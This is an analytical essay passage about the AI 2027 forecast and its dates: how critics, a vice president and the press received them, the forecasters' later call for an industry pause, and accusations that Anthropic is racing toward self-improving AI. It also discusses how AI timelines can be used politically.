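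Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't seem to have chosen the year in AI 2027 for its effect. When they started writing, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median forecast. His median had moved later by publication, though the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Lifland explained that they kept the date because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The date was partly left over from an earlier draft, though readers of the title might have taken it for a bold prediction or a publicity stunt.

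The group also foresaw that readers would take its forecast as more certain than it was, and Lifland gave this as one reason for writing two endings. Many readers still misunderstood the date. In November 2025 the group added a note to the website saying that it didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 had been its most likely year, not its median. Forecasters who name a story after their most likely year should expect this problem, since even that year will usually be wrong.

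Critics have misread the scenario too. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. That description doesn't fit *AI 2027*, which has a second ending in which people survive. One of its forecasters also gave a 10% chance that even automated coding would come after 2085. El Louadi's more substantial objection is that both works depend on a chain of claims, going back to Good, that an intelligence explosion will lead to superintelligence and then to AI with deadly goals. A reader can doubt any of these steps regardless of the forecast date.

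Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The same reasoning leads to disaster in the scenario's worse ending. Vance may well have held this view before he read *AI 2027*, so the interview doesn't show that the scenario changed his mind or any policy, but it does suggest that a warning about a race can leave a reader more worried about losing the race.

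It is also unclear how much credibility the group has lost over the date. When its forecasts moved to later dates, in the winter of 2025–26, newspapers reported a long delay, but the press still covered the forecasts when they moved earlier again. Nine days after the AI Futures Project published its new dates, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of *Defense One*, a publication about the military, that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. If a missed year damages trust, the damage may show only after 2027.

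### From forecast to campaign

On November 10, 2026, nineteen months after disclaiming any recommendation, Lifland and colleagues called for the whole industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially, and for an international agreement to follow. Their reason depends heavily on the date. They argue that if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, companies will not yet know how to give it the right goals but might still use it to build its successors, and China could probably steal the method for training it. With ten more years, companies might solve both problems without a pause.

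Forecasters who campaign have an incentive to keep their dates early, just as companies that want investment do. This group's record so far suggests that it does not change its dates to suit its campaign. It published later dates in December 2025 and January 2026, even though they made its warnings sound less urgent. A better test will come if the evidence again points to later dates, now that the group has asked the industry to stop.

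Urgency can also reduce the scrutiny a forecast gets. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they wanted to publish quickly because the subject was urgent, and that their modeling might contain errors, though probably not ones that would change the main conclusions. Publishing quickly was reasonable if they were right about the date, but it gave other people less time to check the estimate that made the subject urgent. Tadepalli later concluded that he had updated too hastily on the same METR report.

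No industry-wide pause had followed by early December. On November 30 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Lifland welcomed it as a step in the right direction but said it didn't go far enough. Amodei may have been responding to the forecast, to METR's report, to public criticism or to none of these, so the essay can't be attributed to the forecast's date.

### Anthropic and the race

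A near date can make a race worse because it leaves less time to recover from falling behind. Suppose a company is considering four months of extra safety tests. If superintelligence is ten years away, the company can catch up later, but if it is one year away, the company may never get the chance and so may skip the tests. A near date could also have the opposite effect, by frightening rivals enough that they negotiate. Which effect is stronger depends on how companies and governments behave, and can't be worked out from the logic of the situation alone.

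*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company itself warns that people could lose control of such AI or that it could put too much power in a few hands. The signers also accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its promises. The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports that the organizers also point to the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

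Anthropic has long described its strategy as a bet that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is therefore better to have companies that care about safety at the forefront. Amodei's case against a pause, which Lifland quotes, also depends on his belief that people can build powerful AI safely. If the company came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". This promise is hard to check unless Anthropic says what evidence would change its mind.

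The dispute is partly about whether Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals. If AI would arrive in 2028 with or without Anthropic, the company can make it safer by taking part. If AI would arrive in 2028 with Anthropic but in 2030 without it, everyone loses two years of preparation because of the company, and its safety work has to be worth more than those two years. The company therefore justifies its work partly by forecasting that AI is coming anyway, and that work helps make the forecast come true. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much it helps, because no one can observe when AI would have arrived without Anthropic.

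The statement is an accusation and doesn't show that forecasts caused the race. Money alone can explain much of the race. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold its shares, the largest such sale ever. A document showing that executives canceled a safety test because they had begun to expect superintelligence sooner would be much better evidence. The decision to give up the commitments to pause is the right kind of event to examine, but the expected date caused it only if the company would have kept those commitments had it expected AI later.

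The signers agreed on a statement that named no year. They include Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears of superintelligence, Nate Soares, who thinks it would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a leader of the movement to develop AI faster. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They would not have agreed on a timeline, and asking them to endorse one would have driven many of them away. But the statement didn't stop the sale, so a broad coalition without a date wasn't enough to change what Anthropic did.

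People can also use a deadline to argue for haste without forecasting when superintelligence will arrive. wolajacy thinks now may be the best chance people ever get to build it, because investors would leave during a pause and might not come back. His deadline is the end of the investment boom, much as Yudkowsky's in 2000 was the arrival of nanotechnology. In both arguments, building superintelligence too quickly looks less dangerous than missing the chance.

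### Doubt as a political tool

People can also use doubt for political ends. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), the risk researcher Seth Baum warned that companies might promote skepticism about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had promoted doubt about the harm from smoking. He thought most of the skepticism at the time was honest, and his warning was mainly about what could happen later.

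A company that wanted to delay regulation would only have to keep the timing of superintelligence in doubt, not prove that it is far away, since "nobody knows" is usually enough to postpone a law. The opposite message is more useful for raising money, because investors will pay more for a company that may soon automate most work. An executive might therefore tell investors that superintelligence is close and tell legislators that it is too speculative to regulate.

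An executive who deliberately misstates a forecast would be easier to catch than one who is merely mistaken. A legislator could ask companies for their probability of a superhuman AI researcher by a given year, then compare the answer with what they tell shareholders and what they assume when they order chips. The same check works on people who warn about AI. A forecaster who tells donors there is a 60% chance of such a system by 2030 and tells other researchers 20% has chosen at least one of those numbers for its effect.
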